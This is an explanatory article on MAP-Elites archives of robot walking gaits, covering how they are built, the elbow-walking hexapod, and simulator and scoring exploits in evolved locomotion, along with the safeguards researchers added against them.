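# Unintended gaits and simulator exploits in MAP-Elites robot locomotion archives

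## How MAP-Elites builds an archive of walking gaits

MAP-Elites (short for "multi-dimensional archive of phenotypic elites") is a search algorithm that returns a large collection of different solutions to a problem instead of a single best one. Mouret and Clune (2015) first described it in full in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*. It is a quality-diversity algorithm, which means it searches for solutions that differ from one another and are each good of their type. For a walking robot, the solutions are gaits, and one run can fill an archive with thousands of them.

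Some of these gaits were unintended. In the best-known case, the algorithm searched for a gait in which no foot touches the ground and found one in which the simulated six-legged robot flips onto its back and walks on its elbows. Such cases raise the question of whether an algorithm that tries to fill every compartment of an archive exploits loopholes in the simulated physics or the scoring more often than a search for one good gait would.

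Roboticists want many gaits because a robot that walks well on six legs may barely move on five, and engineers cannot plan for every possible break. In *Robots that can adapt like animals*, Cully, Clune and colleagues (2014) built an archive of fallback gaits. After damage, the robot tries a few stored gaits of different types until one works. Their physical hexapod typically needed about a minute and eight trials. Archives also help with steering. A search for straight walking discards a controller that veers to the right, but an archive sorted by direction can keep it. Chatzilygeroudis, Cully and colleagues (2020) point out in their review of the field, *Quality-Diversity Optimization*, that such a controller is a promising solution for turning right.

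### Controller, simulator, fitness and descriptor

The hexapod of Cully and colleagues has 18 motors, three on each leg. Its controller is a simple program that sets the angle of each motor over time. Each joint repeats the same swing once a second, and three numbers set the swing's size, its timing within the cycle, and the share of the cycle that the joint spends in its upper position. The third motor of each leg mirrors the second, so each leg needs six numbers and the whole robot needs 36. Each number can take 21 values, which makes about 4 × 10^47 possible controllers. That is too many to test, and nobody can tell how the robot will move by reading the 36 numbers.

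MAP-Elites tests each gait in a simulator, a program that computes the robot's motion from the laws of mechanics. The simulator here uses the Open Dynamics Engine, a widely used physics library, and a model of the undamaged robot on flat ground. Simulated trials take computing time but don't wear out the robot's gearboxes. They are also approximate, and roboticists call the resulting difference between simulated and physical performance the reality gap.

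Each simulated trial yields two measurements. The fitness score is the distance the robot covers in a set direction in five seconds. The descriptor identifies the type of gait. For the hexapod, it consists of six duty factors, one per leg. A leg's duty factor is the fraction of time its foot touches the ground. Every 30 milliseconds, the simulator logs a 1 for each foot that is down and a 0 for each that is up, and the duty factor is the average of that foot's readings. A foot that is down in 100 of 160 readings has a duty factor of 0.625.

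Chatzilygeroudis and colleagues write that the descriptor covers how a solution solves the problem, and the fitness covers how well. A steady walk on all six legs and a hobble on four have different descriptors, and neither counts as better for that reason. The duty factor is an outcome of how the robot moves, and the controller has no setting for it. A robot that has fallen over may hardly use its feet, and its logged duty factors will be low. Descriptors of this kind remain in use. *Behavioral Foundation Models for Quality Diversity* (2026) sorts the gaits of two simulated walkers by how much of the time the front and back feet are on the ground.

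The experimenter divides each descriptor dimension into levels, and each combination of levels is one cell of the archive. Cully and colleagues used five levels (0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1) for each of six legs, which gives 5^6 = 15,625 cells. The number of cells grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, so Vassiliades, Chatzilygeroudis and Mouret (2016), in *Using Centroidal Voronoi Tessellations to Scale Up the Multi-dimensional Archive*, replaced the grid with a fixed number of regions. Each region still holds one solution.

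### The algorithm

A run starts with random controllers, 400 of them in the hexapod experiment. The program simulates each one and places it in the cell that matches its duty factors. Every later controller is a mutated copy of one already in the archive. To make a copy, the program picks a filled cell, with equal chances for all, and copies its controller. Each of the copy's 36 numbers then has a 5 percent chance of getting a new random value, so on average fewer than two change. The program simulates the copy and uses the measured duty factors to find its cell, which may differ from its parent's. It stores the copy there if the cell is empty or if the copy has a higher fitness than the current controller. The controller stored in a cell is called the cell's elite.

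```
archive = empty grid
repeat I times:
    if this is one of the first G rounds:
        c = random controller
    else:
        parent = random elite from the filled cells
        c = mutated copy of parent
    fitness, descriptor = simulate(c)
    cell = the cell that contains descriptor
    if cell is empty or fitness > fitness of its elite:
        store c and its fitness in cell
return archive
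```

Cully and colleagues ran this loop 40 million times for each archive, which took about two weeks on a 16-core computer and produced roughly 13,000 gaits.

MAP-Elites does not use fitness to choose parents, so an elite that drags itself forward by a few centimeters has as many offspring, on average, as one that covers a meter and a half. The standard version also does not favor parents from thinly explored regions. Pugh, Soros and Stanley (2016) observe in *Quality Diversity* that diversity builds up passively, because cells fill over time and do not empty again. Any pressure towards diversity therefore comes from the last "if" in the pseudocode.

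Breeding from every part of the grid can help the search find elites whose ancestors lie far from them. Mouret and Clune traced the ancestry of elites in an archive of small neural networks and found that most parents were near their offspring in the grid, but whole lineages spanned large parts of it. Many strong elites descended from other strong elites, but often not from those in neighboring cells. The intermediate solutions leading to any one elite were scattered over the grid, so a search confined to one region might have missed them.

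A controller enters the archive if it fills an empty cell or performs better than the solution already in its cell (Flageat and Cully, 2023, *Uncertain Quality-Diversity*). Empty cells have no minimum score, so by default a controller only needs a descriptor, as measured in the simulator, that falls in one. A controller that makes the robot twitch on the spot or move backwards is therefore added if no earlier controller had duty factors in the same range. Experimenters can add their own conditions. In a second experiment, with a robotic arm, Cully and colleagues excluded every pose in which the arm collided with itself.

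Some cells are still empty when the search ends. According to Mouret and Clune, the search may have failed to find a solution that exists, or there may be no solution because the combination of measurements is physically impossible. An empty cell looks the same in both cases. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) describes a hexapod that walked on its elbows and so filled the cell for robots whose feet never touch the ground, which had seemed obviously impossible.

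### An example with nine cells

For example, an archive for a two-legged robot could sort each leg's duty factor into three levels: low (under one third), medium, and high (over two thirds). This gives nine cells. The table lists four controllers in the order they arrive, with invented numbers.

| Controller | Left duty factor | Right duty factor | Cell | Distance | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
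| A | 0.55 | 0.50 | medium, medium | 0.80 m | enters an empty cell |
| B | 0.60 | 0.45 | medium, medium | 1.10 m | replaces A |
| C | 0.50 | 0.60 | medium, medium | 0.95 m | loses to B |
| D | 0.10 | 0.90 | low, high | 0.05 m | enters an empty cell |

The archive now holds B and D. The algorithm kept D because no other controller was in its cell, and discarded C even though C walked 19 times as far as D. In the next round, B and D are equally likely to be the parent.

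Two numbers summarize an archive. Coverage is the share of cells that hold a solution, here 2 out of 9, or 22 percent. For the hexapod, 13,000 gaits in 15,625 cells come to about 83 percent. (Mouret and Clune divide by the number of cells that any run of any algorithm managed to fill, so as not to penalize a search for impossible cells. If only six of the nine cells were ever filled, the same archive would score 33 percent. Coverage figures from different papers are comparable only if the denominators match.)

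The QD-score, for quality-diversity score, adds up the fitness of all the elites and so rewards both filling cells and improving what is in them. In the notation of Pugh, Soros and Stanley, with Q_i for the best fitness in cell i and t for the number of cells,

QD-score = Q_1 + Q_2 + … + Q_t,

where an empty cell counts as 0. The example scores 1.10 + 0.05 = 1.15.

Negative fitness makes this sum misleading, because adding a gait to the archive can lower it. If a fifth controller, E, reaches a new cell by stumbling 0.20 m backwards, coverage rises to 3 out of 9, but the QD-score falls to 0.95. The usual fix is to subtract the lowest fitness value from every score, as *Empirical analysis of PGA-MAP-Elites for Neuroevolution in Uncertain Domains* (2022) does. Here that adds 0.20 to each elite's score, so the three count for 1.30, 0.25 and 0, and the total is 1.55 with or without E.

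An archive can have high coverage and still be poor. Pugh, Soros and Stanley used MAP-Elites to evolve robots that drive through a maze, with 1,024 cells and a maximum QD-score (the summed fitness of all elites) of 1,024,000. Most runs scored between 950,000 and 1,000,000, but three runs that filled every cell scored only 791,000, 680,000 and 421,000 because many of their elites drove around inside a dead end. Those elites lowered the QD-score because trapped robots have low fitness. Spuriously high fitness would not lower it, since a gait that gains a meter from a simulator bug adds as much to the sum as a gait that walks a meter.

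### Four explanations for a strange elite

When an archive contains a gait that looks wrong, or a score that looks too good, there are four things that may have happened.

- **A surprising but physically valid gait.** The robot really can move like that, and nobody had thought of it. Lehman and colleagues put the elbow-walking robot in this class, along with wheeled robots that spun their way towards a light instead of steering to it.
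- **A measurement exploit.** The physics is right, but the score depends on how or when somebody measures. Karl Sims, a pioneer of evolved virtual creatures, scored his on average speed over ten seconds, and they grew tall and fell over.
- **A simulator exploit.** The score depends on an error in the simulated physics. Other creatures of Sims's swam at impossible speeds by twitching small body parts so fast that errors in the simulator's arithmetic piled up and pushed them along.
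- **A score owed to luck.** The controller had one good trial and would not repeat it. Flageat and Cully give the example of a hopping gait, which is likely to fall if the wrong leg happens to start in a raised position. A lucky trial can also put a controller in the wrong cell, and *Don't Bet on Luck Alone* (2023) calls an archive with such misplaced solutions illusory.

The looser term "unintended gait" covers any motion that satisfies the fitness function and the descriptor as written but doesn't match the designer's idea of walking, whatever the explanation.

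By default, MAP-Elites tests each controller once, so a lucky high score can keep a controller in the archive for the rest of the run, even against controllers that usually walk better. Repeating the trial from slightly different starting positions lowers lucky scores, but repeating it from the same position in a simulator without randomness gives the same score. A simulator exploit can survive any number of repeats because the bug is present every time. Detecting it takes a better simulator or a physical robot.

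Measurement exploits can pass both checks, because a tall robot topples as reliably in the laboratory as in simulation. Preventing them requires changing the scoring. Sims removed the advantage of height by giving each creature time to settle before its motion counted.

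## The six-legged robot that walked on its elbows

The elbow-walking gait was in one corner cell of the hexapod archive, where all six duty factors are 0. Cully and colleagues did not expect a gait there, because a robot normally has to put its feet down to walk. The simulated robot walked upside down, on the joints halfway down its legs.

The earliest first-hand account of this gait appears to be *Press material for "Robots that can adapt like animals"* (Cully, Clune and colleagues, 2015), a page the researchers wrote for journalists. Their article in *Nature* does not describe the gait, and comes closest with the phrase "more unexpected forms of locomotion" in two video captions. On the press page, under a question about surprises, the researchers told two stories. In one, their university had waxed the floor for important visitors, and the robot's well-tested gait failed on it. The other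 was the elbow walk. They had selected for gaits in which the feet touch the ground 100 percent of the time, 75 percent, and so on down to 0, and had assumed that evolution could not solve the last case.

### Three accounts from the same people

Lehman and colleagues retold the story in their 2018 preprint and again in the 2020 journal version. Their collection gathers anecdotes from the people who ran the experiments, and all four people who wrote the hexapod article are among its co-authors. The article and the two retellings are therefore first-hand but not independent. They agree on what the robot did but differ in a few details that matter later.

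| Account | What the robot did | Start of the trial | Where the story appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press material, 2015 | "crawled on its elbows" | no mention | answer to a question about surprises |
| Lehman and colleagues, 2018 preprint | "happily walked on its elbows" | first few tenths of a second ignored | "Unexpectedly Good Solutions" |
| Lehman and colleagues, 2020 journal version | "successfully walked on its elbows" | first few tenths of a second ignored | "Unexpected, Yet Valid, Solutions" |

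The archive came from a simulation of the undamaged robot, and the robot that flipped over had six working legs. The press material states that the researchers did not compute gaits for particular injuries in advance. Two phrases in the later versions could mislead a reader about this, because they describe evolution's task as finding out how to walk with broken legs or motors.

A figure caption in both versions also describes the robot's task as walking fast without touching the ground with its feet, but nobody set that task separately. MAP-Elites searches all the cells in the same run, and a mutated copy of a controller can land in a cell far from its parent's. The elbow walker therefore probably descends from gaits in other cells, and the first controller to reach the corner cell need not have walked at all. A robot that lies on its back waving its legs has six duty factors of 0, as does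 one that rests on its belly with its legs raised, if its joints allow that. Either behavior could have entered the cell while it was empty, even if the robot barely moved from its starting point.

This makes the researchers' surprise a little harder to interpret. Their assumption that the cell was impossible to fill was too strong if taken literally, since a robot that has fallen over can fill it. They presumably meant that no robot in the cell could walk, which the elbow gait disproved.

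### Why the gait was possible

The fitness function measured only distance, so a meter traveled on the robot's back scored the same as a meter traveled on its feet. The simulator could also provide the robot's orientation, which Cully and colleagues used to build a second kind of archive that sorted gaits by how often the body's pitch, roll and yaw were positive or negative. They could easily have written a rule to discard upside-down robots, but their description of the hexapod experiment doesn't include one.

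For the story to be true as told, the simulator must also have recorded ground contact only at the feet. If it had counted contact anywhere on the leg, elbow walking would have produced duty factors well above 0, and the gait would have landed in another cell. The methods section of the *Nature* article refers to whether each "leg" is in contact with the ground, and an elbow is part of a leg, but later accounts specify the foot.

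Brych and Cully (2020), in *Competitiveness of MAP-Elites against Proximal Policy Optimization on Locomotion Tasks*, used a simulated hexapod modeled on the 2015 robot and explained that it can walk upside down because its lower leg extends above the knee joint (the "elbow" of the anecdote). This extension touches nothing when the robot stands upright, but it points down and can serve as a short foot when the robot is on its back.

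The controller happens to suit walking upside down. Each leg has one motor that swings it forward and back and two that raise and lower it. Because the third motor mirrors the second, the lower leg stays vertical as the leg moves up and down. If the robot turns over, the lower leg is still vertical, but with the foot at the top and the stump at the bottom. Lifting a leg towards the robot's back now presses the stump into the floor. The robot in effect has six shorter legs, and the search only has to find a timing that pushes the body in the required direction.

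The flip is harder to explain, because the controller has no separate command for it. It receives no information about the robot's posture and cannot switch to a different program after the robot falls over. The robot must therefore have been flipped either by the same one-second cycle that then carried it along or by the jolt as its legs left their starting positions. A cycle that can both flip an upright robot and propel an upside-down one seems rare, but the search had 40 million attempts to find it.

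The gait could be a simulator exploit, but Brych and Cully's work makes that less likely. They simulated their version of the robot in a different physics engine, DART, and a reinforcement learning algorithm often found an upside-down gait there too. An error found only in the Open Dynamics Engine cannot explain both results, though an error common to both simulations could. For example, both might give the stump more grip than the real part has, which would make the gait look faster than it is. Ruling that out would require testing the gait on a physical robot.

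### The first few tenths of a second

The robot does not start the trial on its back, so its feet presumably touch the ground before it flips. According to the figure caption in Lehman and colleagues, the robot still meets the requirement because the first few tenths of a second do not count. They are excluded in order to measure the gait in its limit cycle, the repeating pattern that a motion settles into, and to disregard the starting position.

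The methods section of Cully and colleagues' paper does not mention this exclusion, and its formula for the duty factor averages the contact readings over all time steps. The two descriptions conflict, but this may not affect where the gait is placed in the archive.

Suppose that a foot is on the ground for the first 0.3 seconds and never again. The simulator takes a reading every 30 milliseconds, or about 167 readings in five seconds, and 10 of them fall in the first 0.3 seconds. Without any exclusion, the duty factor is

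10 / 167 ≈ 0.06.

The value 0.06 falls between the archive's levels of 0 and 0.25. If the program assigns each value to the nearest level, everything below 0.125 counts as 0, so the foot could stay down for about 0.6 seconds before the gait moved to another cell. Rounding down would also put 0.06 at level 0, and only rounding up would put it at 0.25.

Under two of the three obvious rounding rules, the elbow walker keeps its cell whether or not the start counts, provided it gets off its feet quickly. Excluding the start matters more for how people tell the story, because "the feet touch the ground 0 percent of the time" is exactly true only if the first moments don't count. If they do count and values are rounded to the nearest level, being in the cell guarantees only that each foot is down less than 12.5 percent of the time.

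It is also unclear whether the exclusion applies to the distance. A robot that topples in the right direction moves its body forward before taking a step, as Sims's tall creatures did when they fell over. If the measured distance includes the fall, the elbow walker gets a one-time bonus. A bonus of 10 centimeters would make up half of a 20-centimeter score but would hardly matter in a score of a meter and a half.

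### Is it specification gaming?

Specification gaming is behavior that satisfies the literal wording of an objective without doing what its designers wanted. The people who ran the experiment did not classify the elbow walker this way, although it sounds like a clear example.

Lehman and colleagues sort their 32 anecdotes into four groups. Specification gaming is closest to "misspecified fitness functions", where experimenters ask for something other than what they think they are asking for. "Unintended debugging" covers solutions that exploit unknown faults in software or hardware, and "convergence with biology" covers those that resemble solutions in nature. They place the elbow walker in the fourth group, results that exceeded expectations, which they define as legitimate solutions that neither subvert the experimenter's intent nor exploit a hidden bug.

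There is a good case for that choice. The experimenters wanted variety. In the press material they paraphrase their instruction to the simulator as "find as many different ways to walk as you can", and walking upside down is a different way to walk. The robot did cover the distance in the simulation, with no known error behind the result. Ordinary walking is impossible if no foot may touch the ground, so any solution had to be strange. Sims had to change his scoring because falling towers were crowding out the creatures he wanted, but the elbow walker displaced nothing, since it occupied a cell that no normal gait could use.

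The opposing argument rests on the purpose of the duty factor, which used foot contact as a stand-in for how much the robot uses each leg. The main text of the *Nature* article gives "how much each leg is involved in a gait" as an example of what the dimensions of an archive could describe. The 2018 preprint by Lehman and colleagues more explicitly describes the six dimensions as the percentage of time that each leg is in use, *measured as* the time its foot touches the ground. The 2020 version keeps only the foot contact in that description, but both versions have a caption that describes the corner cell as the one for walking without using any legs.

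By that standard, the elbow walker is in the wrong cell, because it depends on its legs as much as any other walking robot does but stands on a different part of them. Foot contact matches leg use when the robot is upright but not when it turns over, which is how a proxy measure typically fails.

The mismatch could also affect how well the archive works in practice. When the physical robot lost its middle left leg, Cully and colleagues found good replacement gaits in the part of the archive where that leg has a low duty factor, because those gaits rely on it least. An elbow walker has a low duty factor for every leg, so it appears to need none of them, but losing a leg could ruin its gait if it was walking on that leg's elbow. The recovery algorithm also assumes that neighboring cells contain similar behavior. After each physical trial, it adjusts its predictions for nearby gaits, and with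 the settings used on the hexapod, one trial noticeably changed the predictions for about 10 percent of the archive. A failed trial of an upside-down gait would therefore lower the predictions for any upright gaits nearby, even though its failure would not imply theirs.

The two sides are partly discussing different parts of the specification. The fitness function rewarded distance, and the robot covered distance. Nothing in the sources suggests that it did so by a trick, apart from the possible bonus for falling. The descriptor was supposed to capture leg use, and the robot's recorded value is badly wrong. Calling the elbow walker specification gaming is therefore reasonable for the descriptor but misleading for the fitness. In the usual examples, a solution earns a high score that it does not deserve, whereas here the doubtful part is the robot's archive cell.

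How a result is classified also depends largely on how the experimenters felt about it. In another MAP-Elites case, which the collection files under unintended debugging, a robot arm forced open its disabled gripper. The 2018 preprint describes that result as exceeding the experimenters' expectations, while the 2020 version describes the same behavior as undermining their intent. The heading over the elbow walker also changed, from "Unexpectedly Good" to "Unexpected, Yet Valid". The second heading is easier to defend, because none of the three accounts gives a measure of how good the gait was.

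A different descriptor might have prevented the question from arising. In the archive sorted by body orientation, the program records only whether an angle is positive or negative by more than about 0.9 degrees, not its size. A robot that leans slightly to one side and a robot that lies on its back can therefore compete for the same cell, and the upside-down robot survives only if it is faster. Cully and colleagues also tested three descriptors based on the angle of the lower leg, averaged over the time steps when it touches the ground. If only foot contacts count here too, the formula divides by zero for an elbow walker, and the archive has no place for it unless the program supplies a default value. The corner cell exists because the researchers chose to count foot contacts. In simulated tests of damage recovery, all of the alternatives they chose came within 17 percent of the duty factor's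 median speed after 17 trials, so a robot could probably have recovered without using the duty factor.

### Missing details

The most important missing number is the gait's speed. In Cully and colleagues' simulations, the average elite moved at 0.22 meters per second after 20 million trials and the fastest at 0.40, or 1.1 and 2 meters in a five-second trial. An elbow gait that covered a meter in that time would be a real alternative to walking on feet. If it covered only 15 centimeters, it would still keep its cell as long as no faster gait was found for that cell, but "crawled", the word in the 2015 account, would describe it better than "successfully walked". The 2020 figure traces the robot's center of mass over time, but the accompanying text gives no distance.

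The researchers made eight archives from separate random starts, but the accounts describe only one robot and do not report how many archives contained an elbow walker. Without that number, we cannot tell whether this search finds the gait easily or found it once by luck. The archives were very similar in size, with roughly 12,900 to 13,000 filled cells each after 20 million trials, but similar sizes do not show whether the same gait filled the same cell each time.

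Nor do they report how many other cells held upside-down robots. Some arithmetic gives an idea of how much room there was for them. If d_1 to d_6 are the duty factors of the six legs, then

average number of feet on the ground = d_1 + d_2 + … + d_6.

In the hand-designed gait that the researchers used for comparison, two groups of three legs take turns supporting the robot. Each foot is down about half the time, so on average about three of the six feet touch the ground. A robot needs at least three feet down to stay balanced at all times without hopping or leaning on anything else.

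Many cells are below that minimum. If the program rounds to the nearest level, each recorded duty factor is at most 0.125 lower than the true one, and the sum over six legs is at most 0.75 lower. Any gait in a cell whose six levels add up to 2.25 or less therefore has fewer than three feet on the ground on average. There are 3,745 such cells, or 24 percent of the archive. About 2,600 cells in the whole archive were empty, so even if all of them were in this group, more than a thousand cells in it were filled.

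These gaits cannot all be upside down. In some the robot probably hops, and in others it may drag its body or fall over. But in every one it spends some time with fewer than three feet on the ground, and the elbow walker is the extreme case. Its closest neighbors are the 63 other cells in which every leg is at 0 or 0.25. A robot that flips over a little late, or occasionally brushes the floor with a foot, would be in one of those cells, so there are probably other elbow walkers.

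It is also unknown whether anyone tried the gait on the physical robot, and Cully and colleagues' set-up was poorly suited to testing it. The robot estimated its movement with a depth camera mounted on top of its body, which would have been underneath when the robot was upside down. When damage made the robot turn over, the software sometimes measured a false movement of several meters forward or backward. The researchers therefore replaced every reading below zero or above two meters with zero, so an elbow walker could have scored zero even if it had crossed the floor successfully.

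The recovery algorithm was unlikely to try the elbow walk in any case. It starts with the gait that has the highest predicted speed and typically stops after a few trials, so it would have reached the elbow walk only if the simulated version was among the fastest in the archive or if most of the faster gaits had failed. A deliberate test with an external camera would be more informative, and would also show whether the tops of the lower legs can carry the robot's weight without damage, which can't be determined from the simulated distance.

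It should be possible to close some of these gaps without a robot. Cully's released code includes generated archives and a program that loads one and shows the simulated hexapod moving. The MAP-Elites code for the hexapod is also public, and would show which rounding rule was used and how the first few tenths of a second were treated. If the released archives are among the eight from the article, their corner cells would show how fast the elbow walk was and how often the search found it. A newer version, ResiBots' *ite v2*, also comes with ready-made archives and points to code for generating more. Enough new runs would show how often the corner cell ends up with a robot that walks and how often with one that just lies on its back.

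## Other reported cases, and the safeguards researchers built in

MAP-Elites produced unexpected results besides the elbow walker. In one, described in the collection by Lehman and colleagues, a robot arm forced open its disabled gripper. This case involves handling objects rather than walking, and it is harder to classify.

### The disabled gripper

Ecarlat and colleagues wanted a large set of controllers that would move a small box to as many places on a table as possible. With a working gripper, MAP-Elites found controllers that pushed the box, picked it up, and launched it into a basket in front of the robot. The researchers then disabled the gripper so it could not open or close, and expected only clumsy pushing.

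Some controllers picked the box up anyway. In the published snapshots, the arm starts with its gripper closed and pushes the box towards its base. It then moves the gripper close to the base and sweeps it quickly across the table. The impact forces the fingers apart, leaving the box held firmly between them. The arm can then carry the box to a wide range of positions.

Whether a real arm could do this depends on what "disabled" meant in the simulation. An outside force can often turn an unpowered motor, and stiff fingers would then clamp whatever had wedged them open. A gripper with locked gears would not give way, so the grasp would depend on a simulated joint that was too weak. Lehman and colleagues don't make clear which case applies, so the grasp could be a valid surprise or a simulator exploit.

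A search with a single goal and no archive has produced a very similar result, so this kind of exploit does not require diversity pressure. That pressure may still have contributed here, because a controller that can hold the box reaches many cells that a controller that pushes it cannot. In 1996, Moriarty and Miikkulainen were evolving neural networks to bring a simulated arm's tip to a point in the air, and noticed that evolution was taking five times as long as before. A bug in their modified simulator had disabled the arm's main motor. The arm still reached its targets by turning its elbow slowly away and whipping it back, so that inertia swung the whole robot round a little each time.

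### Free energy from bad arithmetic

The best-documented physics exploits in evolved locomotion also come from searches without a MAP-Elites archive. Sims's twitching swimmers are the classic case. His simulator at first used Euler's method, which advances the motion in small time steps and treats speed and acceleration as constant within each step. This approximation works well for slow movements but becomes very inaccurate when movements are fast.

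The size of the error is easy to work out for a limb that swings back and forth like a weight on a spring, with no friction. If the limb swings at ω radians per second and each time step lasts h seconds, one Euler step multiplies the limb's energy by

1 + (hω)².

The correct factor is 1. With a step of 0.01 seconds (an example, not Sims's setting), a limb that swings once a second gains 0.4 percent more energy per step, and one that swings ten times a second gains 39 percent. Water resistance removes some of that energy, but the gain grows with the square of the frequency, so rapid twitching helped much more than a slow stroke.

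Sims found another bug when he evolved creatures to jump. If the corners of two body parts touched in a certain way, an error in the collision code threw the creature into the air. After he patched such bugs, evolution still found many interesting ways to move that obeyed the laws of physics.

Cheney and colleagues evolved soft robots made of many small cells. Their simulator used shorter time steps for robots with more cells, which it treated as less stable, and longer ones for simpler robots to save computing time. The robots evolved to have only a few cells, which gave them long time steps. A cell moving down at speed v can be a distance v × h below the surface after a time step of length h, before the program next checks for contact, so a longer time step lets the cell sink deeper. The physics engine then pushed the cell back out, adding energy that the robot had not supplied, and the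 robots vibrated and drifted swiftly across the floor. The researchers fixed this by increasing the damping on ground contact, raising the minimum body size, and changing how the time step was calculated.

The 2015 hexapod had less opportunity for either trick. Its body was fixed, so the search could not shrink it, and each joint repeated its swing only once a second. The amount of freedom in the controller and body probably matters as much as the search algorithm.

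Some unintended behaviors exploited the scoring rule rather than errors in the simulated physics. Krcah bred simulated creatures to jump, and first scored them by the greatest height their center of gravity reached. Some grew into tall towers that stood still. He then scored the height reached by whichever block had started lowest. This produced creatures with a heavy head on a long pole, which kicked off, fell head first, and swung the foot of the pole high into the air. These creatures scored almost ten times better without jumping.

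### The record for gait archives

There seems to be no published report of a simulator exploit in a MAP-Elites archive of walking gaits, or at least none that is easy to find, though one could be in an appendix or a thesis. The literature does describe a few cases that come close, and several simulators whose makers knew that some of the physics was wrong.

*Diversity-based Design Assist for Large Legged Robots* (Howard, Lowe and Geles, 2020) describes the case that comes closest to a simulator exploit without clearly being one. The study used MAP-Elites to explore designs for walking robots about two meters tall. Its archive sorted robots by body features, such as leg length, mass and number of legs, rather than by gait, and fitness rewarded walking far on little energy. One design is a low robot with a "pond skater" style of walking that uses little energy but puts high stress on its structure.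 The simulator modeled the legs as rigid boxes, which cannot bend or snap, so the stress did not lower the design's score. If real carbon-fiber legs would break, the score depends on physics that the simulator left out. Howard and colleagues joke that the design might suit skating over ice, and note that a designer can easily remove it.

*Approximating Gradients for Differentiable Quality Diversity in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports another case, which came to light when someone watched the gaits. The paper compared MAP-Elites with newer algorithms on several simulated walkers. On a one-legged hopper, MAP-Elites had a significantly higher QD-score than one of its rivals, but its solutions looked worse than their recorded scores implied. The paper suggests that luck inflated the scores, since each solution had only one trial before it entered the archive. That is plausible, though the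 comparison does not rule out other causes.

Other researchers describe gaps in their physics that a gait could use, without reporting that one did:

- Templier, Janmohamed and colleagues (2025), in *Time to Play*, evolved gaits in Brax, a simulator that runs many trials in parallel. They point out that its motors deliver full torque at any speed, so nothing caps their power as it would in a real motor. Fast, forceful leg movements are therefore cheaper than they should be.
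- Nordmoen, Veenstra and colleagues (2020), in *MAP-Elites enables Powerful Stepping Stones and Diversity for Modular Robotics*, simulated robots built from modules that magnets hold together. Their physics engine could not model a connection that breaks under force, so a simulated robot can thrash about in ways that would pull a real one apart.

Howard and colleagues closed the first of these gaps in their own simulator by making stronger motors heavier, so a design that gained torque also had to carry extra weight. They based the motor weights on data from commercial motors.

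The way researchers report results also makes exploits hard to see. *Structure-Conditioned Actor-Critic Branches for Quality-Diversity Reinforcement Learning* (2026) evaluates archives for four standard simulated robots by QD-score, coverage, number of filled cells, best return and average return. Templier and colleagues track best fitness and coverage. None of these metrics would reveal a gait that slides by exploiting an error in simulated contact.

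Short searches might also miss rare exploits. The hexapod search used 40 million trials and Templier and colleagues ran 10 million, but Howard and colleagues ran only about 240,000 per experiment, and some of the studies below used 20,000 to 100,000.

The table sorts the cases in this section by the most likely explanation.

| Case | MAP-Elites? | Likely explanation | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
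| Arm forces its disabled gripper open | yes | valid surprise or simulator exploit | whether a box could push the real fingers apart |
| Arm turns by whipping its elbow | no | valid surprise | inertia replaces the dead motor |
| Jumper swings its foot into the air | no | measurement exploit | the score follows one block |
| Swimmer twitches small body parts | no | simulator exploit | errors of Euler's method add energy |
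| Soft robot vibrates along the floor | no | simulator exploit | long time steps let cells sink into the ground |
| "Pond skater" robot | yes | valid surprise or simulator exploit | whether real legs could bear the stress |
| Hopper does worse than its recorded score | yes | luck | one good trial set the score |

All the clear simulator exploits in the table come from experiments that did not use MAP-Elites. Exploits can therefore arise without diversity pressure, but MAP-Elites archives may still contain them.

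### Penalties and falls

The rules that researchers add to a search are a second, indirect source of evidence of unintended behavior. A rule against flipping over suggests that researchers saw robots flip or expected them to. The rules also determine which strange gaits could survive the search and be reported.

The most detailed set comes from Samuelsen and Glette (2018), in *Multi-objective Analysis of MAP-Elites Performance*. They built archives for four simulated robots with four or six legs, and sorted the gaits by turning rate and forward speed. Since speed was already in the descriptor, the fitness score could reward good posture instead:

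Penalty = 10 × S + P + 10^(−h/0.05)

fitness = the larger of 0 and −5 × log10(Penalty).

Here S measures how far the robot strays sideways from a smooth path, P is the average size of the body's pitch (its nose-up or nose-down tilt), and h is the average height of the body. If the units are meters and radians, a robot with S = 0.01, P = 0.1 and h = 0.15 (15 centimeters) scores about 3.5. If the body sinks to 5 centimeters, the score falls to 2.6. If the body stays at 15 centimeters but its average tilt rises to half a radian (29 degrees), the score falls to 1.1.

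These penalties discourage belly-dragging, rearing up and skidding sideways. But they only affect which of two gaits keeps a cell, so a robot with a fitness of 0 can still enter an empty one. The formula can also miss robots on their backs, because a robot that has rolled over sideways can again have a pitch near zero, and its legs may hold its body well off the floor. A physics error that makes an upright robot glide forward would bring no penalty either. It would move the gait to a faster cell, where there may be few gaits that work without such an error to compete with it.

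Samuelsen and Glette did not restart the simulator between gaits, so each gait began in whatever position the last one had left the robot. A separate rule for flipped robots ended the whole search if the robot was tilted or flipped for 20 evaluations in a row. The count restarted if a gait set the robot upright. Each evaluation took one second to settle and four seconds to measure, so a robot could lie on its back for 100 simulated seconds before the search ended. The rule keeps a stranded robot from wasting the rest of a search, but the published procedure includes no step that removes gaits measured upside down. Some of those may have been good gaits that scored badly only because an earlier gait had flipped the robot.

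Leaving the first second unmeasured is a useful safeguard because, like the settling time Sims introduced, it prevents a robot from gaining credit for toppling forward at the start.

A stricter approach is to stop the trial when the robot falls. Nordmoen, Ellefsen and Glette, in *Combining MAP-Elites and Incremental Evolution to Generate Gaits*, did this with a simulated four-legged robot whose legs stand under its body like a dog's, which makes it easy to tip over. A robot that fell scored the number of seconds it had stayed up, and one that lasted the full ten seconds scored ten plus a bonus for keeping its body from rocking. Within a cell, any gait that stayed up therefore beat any gait that fell.

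The researchers kept gaits that ended in a fall in the archive during the search, because early on there was little else to breed from, and removed them before calculating the results. This is a sensible compromise, since the failures can serve as stepping stones without inflating the final coverage. The search could not have found a gait that walks on the elbows, because the trial would have ended as the robot tipped over. It would also have missed robots that roll, or that fall and get up again, either of which could be valuable after damage. The bonus for keeping the body steady also puts bounding gaits at a disadvantage wherever a steadier gait reaches the same speed and turning rate.

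Nordmoen and colleagues examined the gaits their quadruped search produced and reported that every version of the controller found satisfactory ones. The search had little room to produce strange gaits because it could change only how far the joints swung, using between 3 and 12 numbers, while the timing of the legs stayed fixed. Still, an upright robot that slid forward on a contact error would have passed every rule and received a bonus for keeping its body steady.

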